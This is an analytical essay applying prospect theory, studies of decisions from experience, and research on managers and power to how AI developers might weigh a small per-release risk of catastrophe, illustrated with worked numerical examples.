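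People often ignore small risks, but how many do so seems to depend on the experiment. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reported laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, possibly because they refuse to protect themselves against anything below some threshold of probability. But in a later experiment, volunteers who stood to lose money they had earned in a quiz insured more often against the rarer losses when the expected loss was the same.

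Neglecting a small probability needn't be irrational either. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) offer a theory in which people maximize expected utility but have to spend time or money to find out how likely a rare disaster is. If the effort doesn't seem worthwhile, they never find out and don't insure, even at a good price. For a developer, finding out might mean months of testing and a delayed release. A developer whose first guess is that the danger is negligible has little reason to do that testing, so the guess can persist because nobody checks it.

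In most of these experiments people knew the exact probability, which a developer never does. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) compared exact with ambiguous probabilities in an insurance experiment with very small chances and large sums of money. In both cases, many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people would pay nothing, and those willing to pay would pay more. This suggests that not knowing the exact probability might make developers somewhat more careful.

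Making the ambiguous probability 1,000 times higher hardly changed what people would pay. That amount depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was. If developers respond similarly, a worried developer might take the same precautions against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against 1 in 100, and an unworried one might take none against either. Better estimates of the risk would then change their decisions less than one would hope.

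### One trip or a lifetime of driving

Whether a chance seems too small to matter also depends on how many exposures to the risk a person considers at once. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, used this to explain why so many drivers didn't wear seat belts. If the chance of dying in a crash is 1 in 4 million per trip, few people would bother to protect themselves on a single trip, but over 40,000 trips the chance adds up to about 1%. Slovic and colleagues argued that drivers who thought about a lifetime of driving might take the danger more seriously and buckle up.

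Research has found that the probability of a hazard influences people's precautions more than the size of the harm does. If this holds for AI developers, telling them that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people instead of one million may do little to make them more cautious as long as the chance seems tiny to them.

The same goes for a developer who would ignore a 1-in-1,000 risk from each of fifty releases but not their combined risk of 4.9%. But the broader view doesn't make every developer more careful. A developer who follows the formulas and never rounds a probability to zero gives the 1-in-1,000 chance a weight of about 0.84%, more than eight times its real size, and refuses a single release if L is above roughly 8,800.

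Now suppose the same developer treats all fifty releases as one gamble, with a 4.9% chance of losing L and otherwise a gain of 5,000. It accepts an L of up to about 19,000, because it gives the 4.9% chance a weight of only 11%, a little over twice its real size. Considering the releases together makes this developer bolder. Thinking about risk over a lifetime makes people more cautious only if they would otherwise have ignored the individual risks, as many drivers apparently did.

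### A developer that is falling behind

So far we have assumed that the developer judges outcomes against its present position, so holding back is neither a gain nor a loss. A company in a race may instead be counting on the 100 from a successful release, or expect a rival to take its customers. Holding back then feels like a sure loss of 100, a successful release only avoids that loss, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of L + 100.

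The outcomes have not changed, so by expected value the limit for L is still 9,900. Under prospect theory, the limit rises from 1,400 to about 3,800. Both options now involve losses, so loss aversion no longer favors holding back.

A limit of 3,800 is still cautious compared with expected value. With median parameters, Tversky and Kahneman's formulas imply that people who face a sure loss become reckless once the chance of a larger loss is above about 25%, when they start taking gambles that are worse on average. For example, losing $100 for certain feels as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, although the average loss from the gamble is $128.

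A company far behind its rivals may well face such odds, because its next model will probably fail to catch up. Suppose it can accept a sure loss of 100 or start a crash program. The program has a 40% chance of avoiding any loss, a 59% chance of failing and raising the loss to 170, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of L. Since 0.59 × 170 is 100.3, the program's expected loss is larger than the sure loss even without counting the catastrophe.

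Prospect theory predicts that the company may start the program anyway. The catastrophe is the worst outcome, so its 1% chance gets a weight of 4.0%. The 59% chance of ordinary failure gets a weight of 47.8%, which is the weight of a 60% chance minus the weight of a 1% chance. With these weights, the program seems better than the sure loss when L is below about 760.

An L of 760 is only a few times the cost of an ordinary failure. Being behind therefore makes the company gamble with its money, but doesn't by itself explain why it would risk a catastrophe. To do that, the company also has to ignore the 1% chance of catastrophe, which makes the program look attractive however large L is. The most worrying case in prospect theory is a company that dreads losing its position and rounds that chance to zero.

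### Dividing money among existential risks

Experiments on insurance and lotteries are weak evidence of how people think when human survival is at stake. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested this more directly in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asking 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organization that tries to prevent human extinction. Each participant had a hypothetical $100 million to divide among efforts to prevent three independent disasters. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce its probability. Their goal was to minimize the chance that any of the three would happen.

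Humanity has to survive all three disasters, so its overall chance of survival is the three survival probabilities multiplied together. Suppose these are 20%, 50% and 80%, and spending the whole budget on any one disaster would raise the chance of surviving it by 15 percentage points. The overall chance starts at 8%. Splitting the money equally raises it to 11.7%, while spending everything on the most dangerous disaster raises it to 14%. Elga and colleagues prove that disasters should be ranked by the ratio of the chance of surviving each one to the amount the money would improve that chance, with the lowest ratio getting the highest priority.

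Participants spread their money too evenly. On a scale where 0 means giving everything to one disaster and 1.10 means an equal split, they averaged 1.03 in the first experiment, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations. They correctly gave more to disasters that money could do more to prevent, but too little to those that humanity was least likely to survive.

Elga and colleagues then tried to make the problem easier. They described the chance of survival instead of the chance of disaster, and told some participants the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival probability. Neither change improved the allocations. The factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of the participants who saw them failed an attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

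The mistake would matter much less for a developer if all its risks were small. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 98% and 99%, adding half a percentage point to the first makes the overall chance 97.515%, and adding it to the second makes it 97.510%. The experiment used probabilities from across the whole scale, so many of its disasters were far more likely than 1%. The participants were all laypeople, and the experiment did not offer them any private gain for accepting more danger.

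For these reasons, the experiment can't show whether a developer would overweight or ignore a 1% chance of catastrophe. It does show that people can know every relevant probability and still combine them badly. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers a few complete plans, each labeled with the total risk that would remain. A developer could do the same when choosing between safeguards against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

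### From a few hundred dollars to extinction

The basic findings of prospect theory are solid. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated the 1979 paper's questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held up for 94% of the questions, although some effects were weaker.

Education, experience and higher stakes don't seem to eliminate these patterns. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of experienced oil executives that found the fourfold pattern for large but hypothetical sums. The two also gave 156 money managers two choices between bets on the stock market. Most preferred a sure $25,000 to a bet that might pay $75,000 or nothing, but most took the riskier bet when neither option was certain. Fifty-three percent gave a combination of answers that is inconsistent with expected utility.

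In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. Even at these stakes, they valued a 5% chance of winning a prize at three times its expected value. This is good evidence that people overweight small chances of winning real money. It is weaker evidence about losses, because researchers can't realistically make volunteers lose three months' income.

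Extrapolating from these experiments to extinction is a much bigger leap than extrapolating from students to oil executives. The formula for losses was fitted to gambles of up to $400, and applying it to extinction stretches it across ten orders of magnitude. Its result, that eight billion deaths would feel about 520 million times as bad as one, is therefore not credible. Tversky and Kahneman expect people to avoid small chances of loss only "provided the outcomes are not extreme".

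A volunteer who loses $40 in the laboratory can compare the result with what they had before, but after an extinction nobody is left to make the comparison. The volunteers also risked their own money, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Prospect theory has no rule for how much those people's losses count.

The experiments also tell people the probability and ask them to use it. Interviews with managers suggest that many pay little attention to probabilities, and no one can tell a developer the true chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe. The developer does have a growing number of past releases that went well. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that when people learn about rare events only from what they have seen happen, they tend to give them too little weight rather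 than too much.

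## How people weigh rare events they learn about from experience

Few of the risks people take come with a stated probability. Someone who crosses a busy street or lends money to a friend has to judge the danger from what has happened before. Hertwig and colleagues call such choices decisions from experience, and use childhood vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to show how they differ from decisions based on stated probabilities. Parents who look up the side effects learn that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors know these figures too, but they have vaccinated many children and seen almost no such cases. Parents and doctors may therefore disagree about the vaccine even though they have the same statistics.

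AI developers are in a similar position to the doctors. They have read warnings about catastrophe, but they have also released one model after another without causing one. Most of the public knows the danger only from descriptions. If the same difference holds for AI, developers will worry less than outsiders who estimate the risk to be just as high. The doctors' calm about the vaccine is justified, so the comparison doesn't settle who is right about AI.

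### Two unmarked buttons

Hertwig and colleagues tested the idea in 2004 with 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel. Half read the odds for several pairs of gambles and chose one gamble from each pair. The other half saw two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each click showed one random outcome of the gamble behind that button, and the students could click as often as they liked for free. Once they felt confident, they chose one of the two gambles to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. For each of the six pairs of gambles, 25 students read the odds and another 25 sampled outcomes.

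| Riskier option | Alternative | Chose the riskier option after reading the odds | Chose the riskier option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
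| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32 is the closest to a developer's decision. Holding back brings a small, certain loss, while going ahead usually brings no loss but occasionally a much larger one. The gamble's expected loss is 3.2, slightly worse than the certain loss. Nine of the 25 students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 18 of the 25 who sampled.

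Prospect theory correctly predicts that most students who read the odds would choose the certain loss over the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman's formulas give a 10% chance of a loss a weight of 17%, and any weight above about 12.5% makes the certain loss look better. But the theory predicts the same choice for the students who sampled, and most of them gambled.

In all six pairs, sampling reduced the influence of the rarer outcome, whether it was good or bad. It didn't make the students bolder in general, since fewer of them gambled after sampling when the rare outcome was a prize of 32 instead of a loss. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference for the 20% chance of winning 4 could plausibly have been random.

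### Why rare events lose influence

The simplest cause is that people stop looking too soon. The students clicked a median of 15 times per pair, or about seven times per button. Someone who clicks seven times on a button with a 10% chance of a large loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

Longer samples also tend to include a rare event less often than its probability implies. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance. About 285 will see the event exactly twice, the expected number, and 323 will see it more often, but 392 will see it once or never. In the experiment, an average of 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

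The outcomes students saw while sampling strongly affected their choices. Of the 25 students who sampled a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32, 12 saw the loss in less than 10% of their samples. All 12 took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the other 13.

People may also give more weight to recent outcomes than to earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, so even people who saw one earlier can come to give it less weight.

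Later research changed the interpretation of this result. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined 80 data sets with more than 6,000 participants and found that recent outcomes influenced choices more than earlier ones only when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. The effect disappeared when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, which makes forgetting an unlikely cause. People may instead stop as soon as they see an outcome that convinces them, so the last outcomes match their choice. AI developers also decide when to stop testing a model, and a developer that stops after a run of reassuring results would be doing much the same.

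Some psychologists have argued that unrepresentative samples explain the whole difference. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) tested this with 121 students from Boston-area universities. One group clicked through every ball in two boxes of 100 balls before choosing between the boxes, and most of them kept a tally. The riskier box offered a 10% chance of $40 or, in another version, a 20% chance of $20. The researchers adjusted the other box for each student so that the two seemed about equally attractive when described. Among students who read the odds, 56% chose the riskier box, compared with 38% of those who had seen every ball. The rare prize still had less influence on people who had learned about it from experience, even though their samples were complete.

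Wulff and colleagues also found that a difference remained across various methods of reducing or removing sampling errors. It averaged about 15 percentage points but ranged from 4 to 26 in single experiments.

The reason for the remaining difference is unclear. Among analyses that estimated decision weights from experience, 12 found that people gave rare events too little weight and 14 found that they gave too much. Most of these weights are measured against how often a person saw an event, which may differ from its true probability. Someone who sees a disaster once in 30 draws, or about 3% of the time, might treat it as a 6% risk. That is too much weight relative to what they saw, but still too little if the true risk is 10%.

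People may instead choose the option whose outcomes have had the higher average so far, without using probabilities at all. When participants had not seen every possible outcome, typically 89% of their choices fitted this rule. If a developer who follows it has made fifty releases that each brought a gain of 100, the average is 100. A loss that has never happened isn't part of that average, so its size doesn't affect the decision.

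### What a clean record can show

Fifty releases are more than most volunteers sampled, but still far too few to measure a small risk. If each release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, a developer has about a 60% chance of completing all fifty without one, which would give an observed rate of zero. A single catastrophe would give a rate of 2%, so no record of fifty releases can match the true rate of 1%.

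A clean record does rule out large risks. The usual way to find the largest risk that remains plausible is to ask how high it could be before a clean record had only a 5% chance of occurring. For fifty releases, this means solving

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. So after fifty releases without a catastrophe, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 6% per release.

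| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest risk per release still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer would need about 300 clean releases to rule out a risk of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

A clean record should still lower a developer's estimate of the risk a little. Suppose a developer initially thinks the risk per release is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of fifty clean releases is 60% if the risk is 1% and 95% if it is 0.1%. The developer should therefore lower the probability that the risk is 1% from 50% to 39%. Its average estimate of the risk per release falls only from 0.55% to 0.45%, which gives it little reason to be less cautious.

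Even this assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the earlier ones. The volunteers' buttons never changed, but the danger from AI may well grow as models become more capable.

### Safe alternatives and risky ones

Hertwig and colleagues found an unusually large gap between choices from description and choices from experience. Wulff and colleagues found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points when they measured how often people chose as if the rare event mattered less, and 13.4 points when they compared how well prospect theory predicts the two kinds of choices. Both figures come from experiments in which people decided how much to sample.

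The gap depends heavily on whether the alternative is safe or risky. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap almost vanished by the measure based on rare events and became much smaller by the one based on prospect theory. Wulff and colleagues suggest that this is partly because both options can contain rare events, so the effects of giving each too little weight cancel out.

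An AI race can resemble either of these cases, depending on what the developer is deciding. Delaying a single release by three months brings a fairly predictable loss, much like the certain loss of 3, so a developer considering a delay will probably be especially prone to give the rare catastrophe too little weight. Leaving the race altogether is itself a risky option, because rivals might take the company's customers or cause the catastrophe themselves. For that decision, the experiments with two risky options seem to be the better guide, and they suggest a much smaller bias.

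But the effects may not cancel out in a race. The selfish company in the earlier example stays out because joining would bring in only 88 but add 198 to its expected loss, by raising the total risk of catastrophe from 10% to 12%. If it gives both probabilities a third of their proper weight, joining seems to bring in 96 and add only 66 to its expected loss, so it joins. The bias doesn't cancel out here because joining makes the same rare event more likely, whereas in the experiments the two options usually had separate rare events, which could be good or bad.

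The larger gap is therefore probably the better guide for most decisions about individual releases. The evidence is weaker for the decision to keep competing, where fear of what rivals would do may matter more than any bias.

### Knowing the risk and taking it anyway

In a second experiment by Barron and Ursino, people who ignored a danger did not think it was unlikely. In each of 100 rounds, 24 students at the Technion chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. The average loss was 3 points per round for either option. After each choice, the students saw the results of both options, and from round 51 onwards they also estimated the probability that the large loss would come up next.

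The students' average estimate was 27%, although the loss had occurred in only about 16% of the rounds they had seen. In the same rounds, they took the gamble 80% of the time. At a probability of 27%, the gamble has an expected loss of 5.4, so anyone who acted on that estimate and wanted to lose as little as possible would have taken the certain loss of 3. Barron and Ursino found that 15 of the 24 students overestimated the probability of the loss but chose as if it hardly mattered.

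One possible objection to this result is that some students may have noticed the large losses becoming rarer. All the students saw the same sequence of outcomes, and ten of its fifteen large losses came in the first 50 rounds. In the last 50 rounds, the gamble lost only 2 points per round on average, so the students who kept taking it did better than those who didn't. But students who noticed the change should also have lowered their estimates, and the average estimate was still far above the actual frequency.

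Barron and Ursino cite another experiment in which people's estimates were accurate rather than exaggerated, but those estimates couldn't explain their choices either. Barron and Ursino have no clear explanation for the conflict between people's estimates and their choices.

If developers are like these students, one of them might sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still act as if it were 1%. The estimate might come from reading arguments about AI, and the behavior from seeing many uneventful releases. A developer who acts less cautiously than their estimate implies therefore isn't necessarily lying about the danger to attract attention, as some critics suspect. It would also be a mistake to predict caution from a high estimate alone. The experiment shows that such a mismatch is possible, but it had only 24 students, so it is poor evidence of how common the mismatch is.

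### Combining description and experience

Developers rarely depend on experience alone. A company that has released dozens of models but never stopped development for a year knows about releasing models from experience and about stopping mainly from descriptions. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) reports two experiments on this kind of choice, with 219 students in Germany and 248 online participants in the United States. Some read the odds of both options, some sampled both, and some read the odds of one and sampled the other.

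When people compared a described option with a sampled one, a rare event had about the same influence in either. In the first experiment, 51% of choices were consistent with overweighting rare events when the rarest event belonged to the described option, and 53% when it belonged to the sampled one. In the second experiment, both figures were 53%. People also showed no general preference for either kind of option. Tiede and colleagues think that people convert the two options into a common form to compare them.

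The same experiments didn't find the usual gap between people who read all the odds and people who sampled everything, so they may be weak evidence that developers would weigh the dangers of releasing and of pausing evenly. In the first experiment, rare events had more influence after sampling than after reading the odds, and in the second there was no clear difference. Tiede and colleagues attribute this to participants drawing larger samples and mostly choosing between two risky options. In their computer simulation of choices between a described and a sampled option, the gap was 1.5 points with 20 samples per option and 4.9 points with five.

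If each AI release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in fifty releases is roughly 60%, about the same as the chance of never seeing a 10% event in five draws. Even a large number of releases can therefore be a very small sample for judging a rare risk.

Developers can also read about the dangers of releasing a model and remember how earlier releases went. Tiede and colleagues cite research in which people who had both a description and experience of every option relied mainly on their experience. In other studies, adding a description of the odds sometimes made people more careful and sometimes made them neglect rare events even more, possibly because the description reassured them by confirming that disasters are rare.

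### Living in a disaster zone

Psychologists at the University of New South Wales and their colleagues built a computer game in which players have both kinds of information. In each of 400 rounds, players choose a house in one of three villages. Houses in the safe village earn 10 points a round. Houses in the other two earn 15, but in every round each of these houses has a 0.9% chance of a disaster that takes away more than 500 points. In one of the risky villages, disasters strike in 1% of rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the other, they strike in 10% of rounds and hit 9%. The game displays these odds throughout.

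Ben Newell, one of the psychologists, describes the first experiments in an article for The Conversation. Some players learned about a disaster only if it hit their own house, others if it hit any house in their village, and a third group if it hit any house on the map. The third group took more risks, although it had the most information. Newell thinks this was because the extra information reinforced the impression that "most of the time nothing bad happens in the risky areas".

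But Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) report in *The day after the disaster* that a later replication with 242 players did not find this effect. The replication was larger than the original experiments, and the researchers had registered its design in advance. The effect would be worrying for AI because better reporting of incidents could make developers bolder, but at present these experiments are no reason to keep quiet about incidents.

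Liang and colleagues also pooled data from seven experiments with 841 players to study how people react to disasters. In half of the rounds, all three villages were about equally good on average, and players chose a risky village 59% of the time. In the other half, a disaster took away 819 points instead of 541, which made the risky villages 25% worse than the safe one on average. Players still chose a risky village 48% of the time, even though they could see the odds.

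Of the 681 players who suffered at least one disaster, 70% moved house immediately after their first. Many of them didn't move to safety, however:

| Reaction to a player's first disaster | Village with rare, large disasters | Village with frequent, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the same village | 48% | 72% |
| Moved to the other risky village | 21% | 7% |
| Moved to the safe village | 31% | 21% |

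The risk to each house was the same in both risky villages, yet players were almost twice as likely to leave after a disaster that had destroyed most of their village. If developers respond the same way, a series of small AI incidents would change their behavior less than a single large one, even if the total harm were the same.

The reactions were also short-lived. After the first round, far fewer players moved. A group of 261 players suffered at least three disasters, so any who moved to safety after an earlier one must have returned to a risky village. Only 18% of this group moved to the safe village after their first disaster, and 21% after their last. Players who suffered more disasters had also chosen risky villages more often, so bad luck alone doesn't explain their repeated disasters. A developer's first response to an accident, including the AI incidents of 2026, may therefore be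 a poor guide to what it does a year later.

Players responded much less to seeing disasters hit other people. After a disaster hit a player's own house, the share of players who moved rose by about 50 percentage points. When it hit neighbors but spared the player, the share rose by 14 points in the village with rare disasters and 8 points in the other. Disasters in a different village had no clear effect. A developer might similarly learn little from an accident at another company, especially if it thinks that company's models or safeguards are very different from its own.

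Players in the game knew the true odds from the start, so a disaster gave them no new information about the risk and no logical reason to move if they hadn't already. A serious AI accident, however, would be evidence that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. A rational developer should therefore react more strongly and for longer than the players did.

### How far the findings apply to AI

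Most of these experiments count any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and in the original one the rarest event had a probability of 2.5%. Only the disaster game comes close to 1%. Since the gap grows with rarity when one option is safe, it might well be larger for an AI catastrophe than in the laboratory. But this has a limit, because many people already ignore a 1% chance when they read about it. Experience can't make them less cautious, so it would mainly affect those who would otherwise have worried.

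Higher stakes don't seem to remove the problem. Wulff and colleagues describe an experiment in which larger payments led people to draw 33 samples instead of 11, but the gap was still 13 percentage points. Making the rare outcome more extreme doesn't necessarily help either. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people took the risky option 79% of the time when its rare outcome was a loss of 40, and only 24% of the time when it was a gain of 40. But losing 40 points is nothing like the end of humanity, which people may fear even if they have never seen anything similar.

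Developers also know more than the students with the unmarked buttons, many of whom didn't know that a large loss was possible. Every AI executive must have heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, which should make complete neglect of the risk less likely than in the original experiment. The disaster game suggests that knowing the odds isn't enough to make people choose safety, but its players could lose only points and a small bonus.

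The biggest difference is that experience can't correct a mistake about extinction. In the original experiment, 13 students saw the loss of 32 at least as often as its probability implied, and 7 of them chose the safe option. The other 12 saw it too rarely, and all of them gambled. Any developer still able to make a decision has never seen human extinction, and is in this respect like those 12. Survivors could learn from a catastrophe that left most people alive, but only after the harm was done.

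Simulations could supply some of the missing experience. Liang and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which people who experienced a flood in virtual reality spent more on flood insurance in later simulations. Stating the total risk over many years also seems to help. In experiments on protection against rare losses, people who saw this total took more precautions, and the effect lasted as they made repeated decisions and saw the results. A developer could use both methods, for example by rehearsing a loss of control over a model and by stating the total risk of such a loss over the next fifty releases. But nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so a simulation could make the danger more vivid without showing how likely it is.

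## Experiments and interviews with powerful people

Most of the evidence on how people weigh rare events comes from students and online volunteers, but the people who run AI companies direct thousands of employees and billions of dollars. Power might affect how they treat risk, and so might whatever helped them gain it. The oldest evidence on this question comes from asking managers about risk.

### What managers want to know

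March and Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) compares how decision theorists define risk with how executives think about it. It draws on two earlier studies. In one, Shapira interviewed 50 American and Israeli executives. In the other, MacCrimmon and colleagues interviewed 129 executives at Canadian and American firms and collected survey answers from 509. *What Is Risk to Managers?* (Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg, 2023) summarizes both studies.

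The executives used the word "risk" almost entirely for bad outcomes, whereas a decision theorist calls a project risky if its outcomes vary widely in either direction. When Shapira asked them to evaluate uncertain prospects, 80% wanted to know the worst outcome or the maximum loss. Only some of them thought of probabilities as part of the risk, and even they cared more about the size of the possible loss. Most felt that somebody ought to put a number on risk, but said they didn't do so themselves.

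In *Risk Taking*, a later book based on a survey of 700 managers, Shapira writes that managers instead imagine a few scenarios and try to stay in control and avoid the most dangerous ones.

An executive who judged risk only by the worst possible outcome would never release an advanced AI model, because that outcome is extinction whether its probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. Since developers do release these models, any executives among them who think like Shapira's managers must either leave extinction out of the scenarios they consider or believe they can prevent it.

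Experiments also suggest that most people don't look for probabilities. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) describes one in which participants evaluated several risky business decisions and could ask for more information. Only 22% asked how likely the outcomes were. When the experimenters gave another group the exact probabilities, fewer than 20% used the word "probability" while thinking aloud.

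Managers do seem to use probabilities when they are given them. Christoffersen and colleagues showed 4,287 chief executives of small and medium-sized Danish companies a hypothetical investment, scaled to the size of their own firm. Each executive saw the likelihood and return of a worst case, a base case and a best case, and rated the risk from 1 to 7. The numbers varied at random between executives. Ratings rose when the worst case was more severe and also when it was more likely. The effect of likelihood is not what one would expect from March and Shapira's account. A better upside made the investment more attractive but did not affect how risky it seemed.

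The Danish executives, however, did not appear to multiply the likelihood of a loss by its size. If a worst case becomes one percentage point more likely, the expected loss rises by $10,000 when $1 million is at stake and by $10 million when $1 billion is. Christoffersen and colleagues found no evidence that a higher likelihood mattered more to the executives when the loss was larger. The executives had nothing to gain or lose from their answers, and they were asked about ordinary business losses. But if AI executives judge risk in the same way, halving the chance of extinction might matter to them about as much as halving the chance of a data leak.

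The interviews and the experiment conflict less than they seem to, because Shapira recorded what executives asked for, while the Danish executives had a table of likelihoods on the screen. An AI executive who never asks for the probability of catastrophe may still take it into account when a safety team supplies it.

### Taking risks and gambling

March and Shapira also report that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Riabacke (2006), in *Managerial Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, uses an earlier study to explain the difference. A gambler can't change the odds, whereas a manager who takes a risk expects to improve them through skill or information. In that study, 73% of managers believed that risk was manageable.

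Riabacke interviewed 12 managers at two Swedish forest companies, and all of them agreed that risk could be managed by someone with correct information, enough knowledge and experience in the field. He also asked them to rank six ways of responding to a problem that involves risk:

| Response | Average rank (1 = most preferred, 6 = least preferred) |
|---|---|
| Collect more information | 1.68 |
| Check different aspects of the problem | 1.86 |
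| Work on the problem to reduce the risk | 2.54 |
| Delay the decision | 4.71 |
| Avoid taking the risk | 5.28 |
| Delegate the decision | 5.50 |

Twelve managers from one industry are a tiny sample, and Riabacke doesn't claim that they represent anyone else, but the gap between the third and fourth rows is large. If AI executives have similar preferences, they will respond to a warning with more tests and new safeguards, and will consider a delay only if those fail.

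Psychologists call it the illusion of control when people believe they have more influence over events than they do. The forest managers did not obviously have this illusion. They mentioned buying insurance, running pilot studies, working through checklists and writing contracts that left part of the risk of a new machine with its supplier, all of which work. An AI developer has good equivalents of these measures for many incidents but fewer for extinction, because no insurer could pay out afterwards, and a pilot study with a weaker model may not reveal a danger that appears only in a stronger one.

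Even a mild illusion of control can reverse a decision. Suppose a new model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and its developer accepts risks of up to 0.2%. The developer believes its safeguards would stop 90% of failures, so it estimates the remaining risk at 0.1% and goes ahead. If the safeguards stop only half of failures, the remaining risk is 0.5%. The developer has then taken 2.5 times the risk it meant to accept, despite estimating the original danger correctly and setting a strict limit.

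Four of the 12 managers made an exception for the worst outcomes. They told Riabacke that they would avoid a risk if the result could be "catastrophic", meaning something the company couldn't cope with. Several added that they would avoid all risks if the company's finances were poor. Prospect theory predicts nearly the opposite for a company facing a probable loss.

March and Shapira's work suggests why both can happen. They found that managers' choices depend heavily on which target has their attention. A manager thinking about the rival ahead may gamble to catch up, while one in the same position who is thinking about bankruptcy becomes careful. If an AI company has fallen behind, its choices may therefore depend heavily on what its executives talk about every week. Extinction probably comes up less often than market share and benchmark scores, which they discuss all the time.

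### Making students feel powerful

Interviews can't show whether power itself makes people bolder, since bold people may be more likely to become managers. Anderson and Galinsky's *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006) reports five studies on this question. The participants were students, according to a press release on Newswise that nonetheless extends the findings to chief executives and heads of state.

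In the first study, students who generally felt powerful were more optimistic about risks. But their optimism could have made them feel powerful, so in the second study the researchers put some students into a powerful frame of mind. Psychologists usually do this by having people write about a time when they had power over someone else. The students put into this frame of mind also became more optimistic about risks.

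In the third study, cues to power that the students did not consciously notice changed their preferences between safe and risky options. Presenting the options as gains or losses had a separate effect. If this holds for executives, a powerful executive whose company is falling behind has two independent reasons to gamble. In the fourth study, students who were feeling powerful were more inclined to have unprotected sex. In the fifth, students with a stronger sense of power took more risks in a face-to-face negotiation by revealing what they wanted.

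Anderson and Galinsky traced the extra risk-taking to optimism, meaning that powerful people think the danger is smaller, not necessarily that they enjoy it or care less about it. An AI executive with this optimism would underestimate the probability of catastrophe, which would matter mainly in close decisions. An executive who accepts risks of up to 1% would need to underestimate a 1.2% risk only slightly to go ahead, but would have to underestimate a 20% risk twentyfold, and nothing in these five studies suggests an error of that size.

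Optimism may also determine who responds to power. Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska (2022), in *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking*, studied three samples of 328, 388 and 267 people. They treat optimism both as a way that power leads to risk-taking and as a trait that changes how strong the effect is. If optimism does change the effect, an average across students is a poor guide to founders, who may be unusually optimistic.

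Other experiments suggest that power's effect on risk-taking depends on whether the power is secure, but their results conflict on the direction. Maner and colleagues found in 2007 that people who strongly wanted power became more cautious when they had it and might lose it. Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky found in 2011 that people with insecure power took more risks than people with secure power, and attributed this to stress. The leaders of AI companies have insecure power, since a rival can overtake them within months, so the two papers imply opposite predictions for them. Caution makes sense for someone who can keep a position by doing nothing, but a company in a race can't, so the 2011 result seems more relevant.

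The evidence for a general effect of power is fairly weak. The direction of the effect changes with the circumstances, and psychologists have failed to reproduce many effects of unnoticed cues like those in the third study. It seems reasonable to expect powerful people to be somewhat more optimistic about risks, but not to estimate by how much.

Students who are briefly made to feel powerful in an experiment also differ from chief executives in how they learn about risks. The experimenter tells the students about the risk directly, whereas chief executives hear about it from subordinates, who may have reasons to keep quiet. One of Riabacke's middle managers said that many of them were afraid of making decisions that "daddy" might disapprove of, and those higher up thought their companies were more decentralized than the middle managers did. An executive who isn't at all optimistic can therefore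 still underestimate a danger because nobody has passed on the bad news.

Real power also brings months of pressure, which no experiment with students reproduces. Kunreuther and colleagues mention an analysis of discussions between the Japanese navy's chief of staff and other officials in 1941. As the decision to attack the United States came closer, the discussions became more rhetorical and did less to bring different considerations together.

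### Politicians and executives in standard tasks

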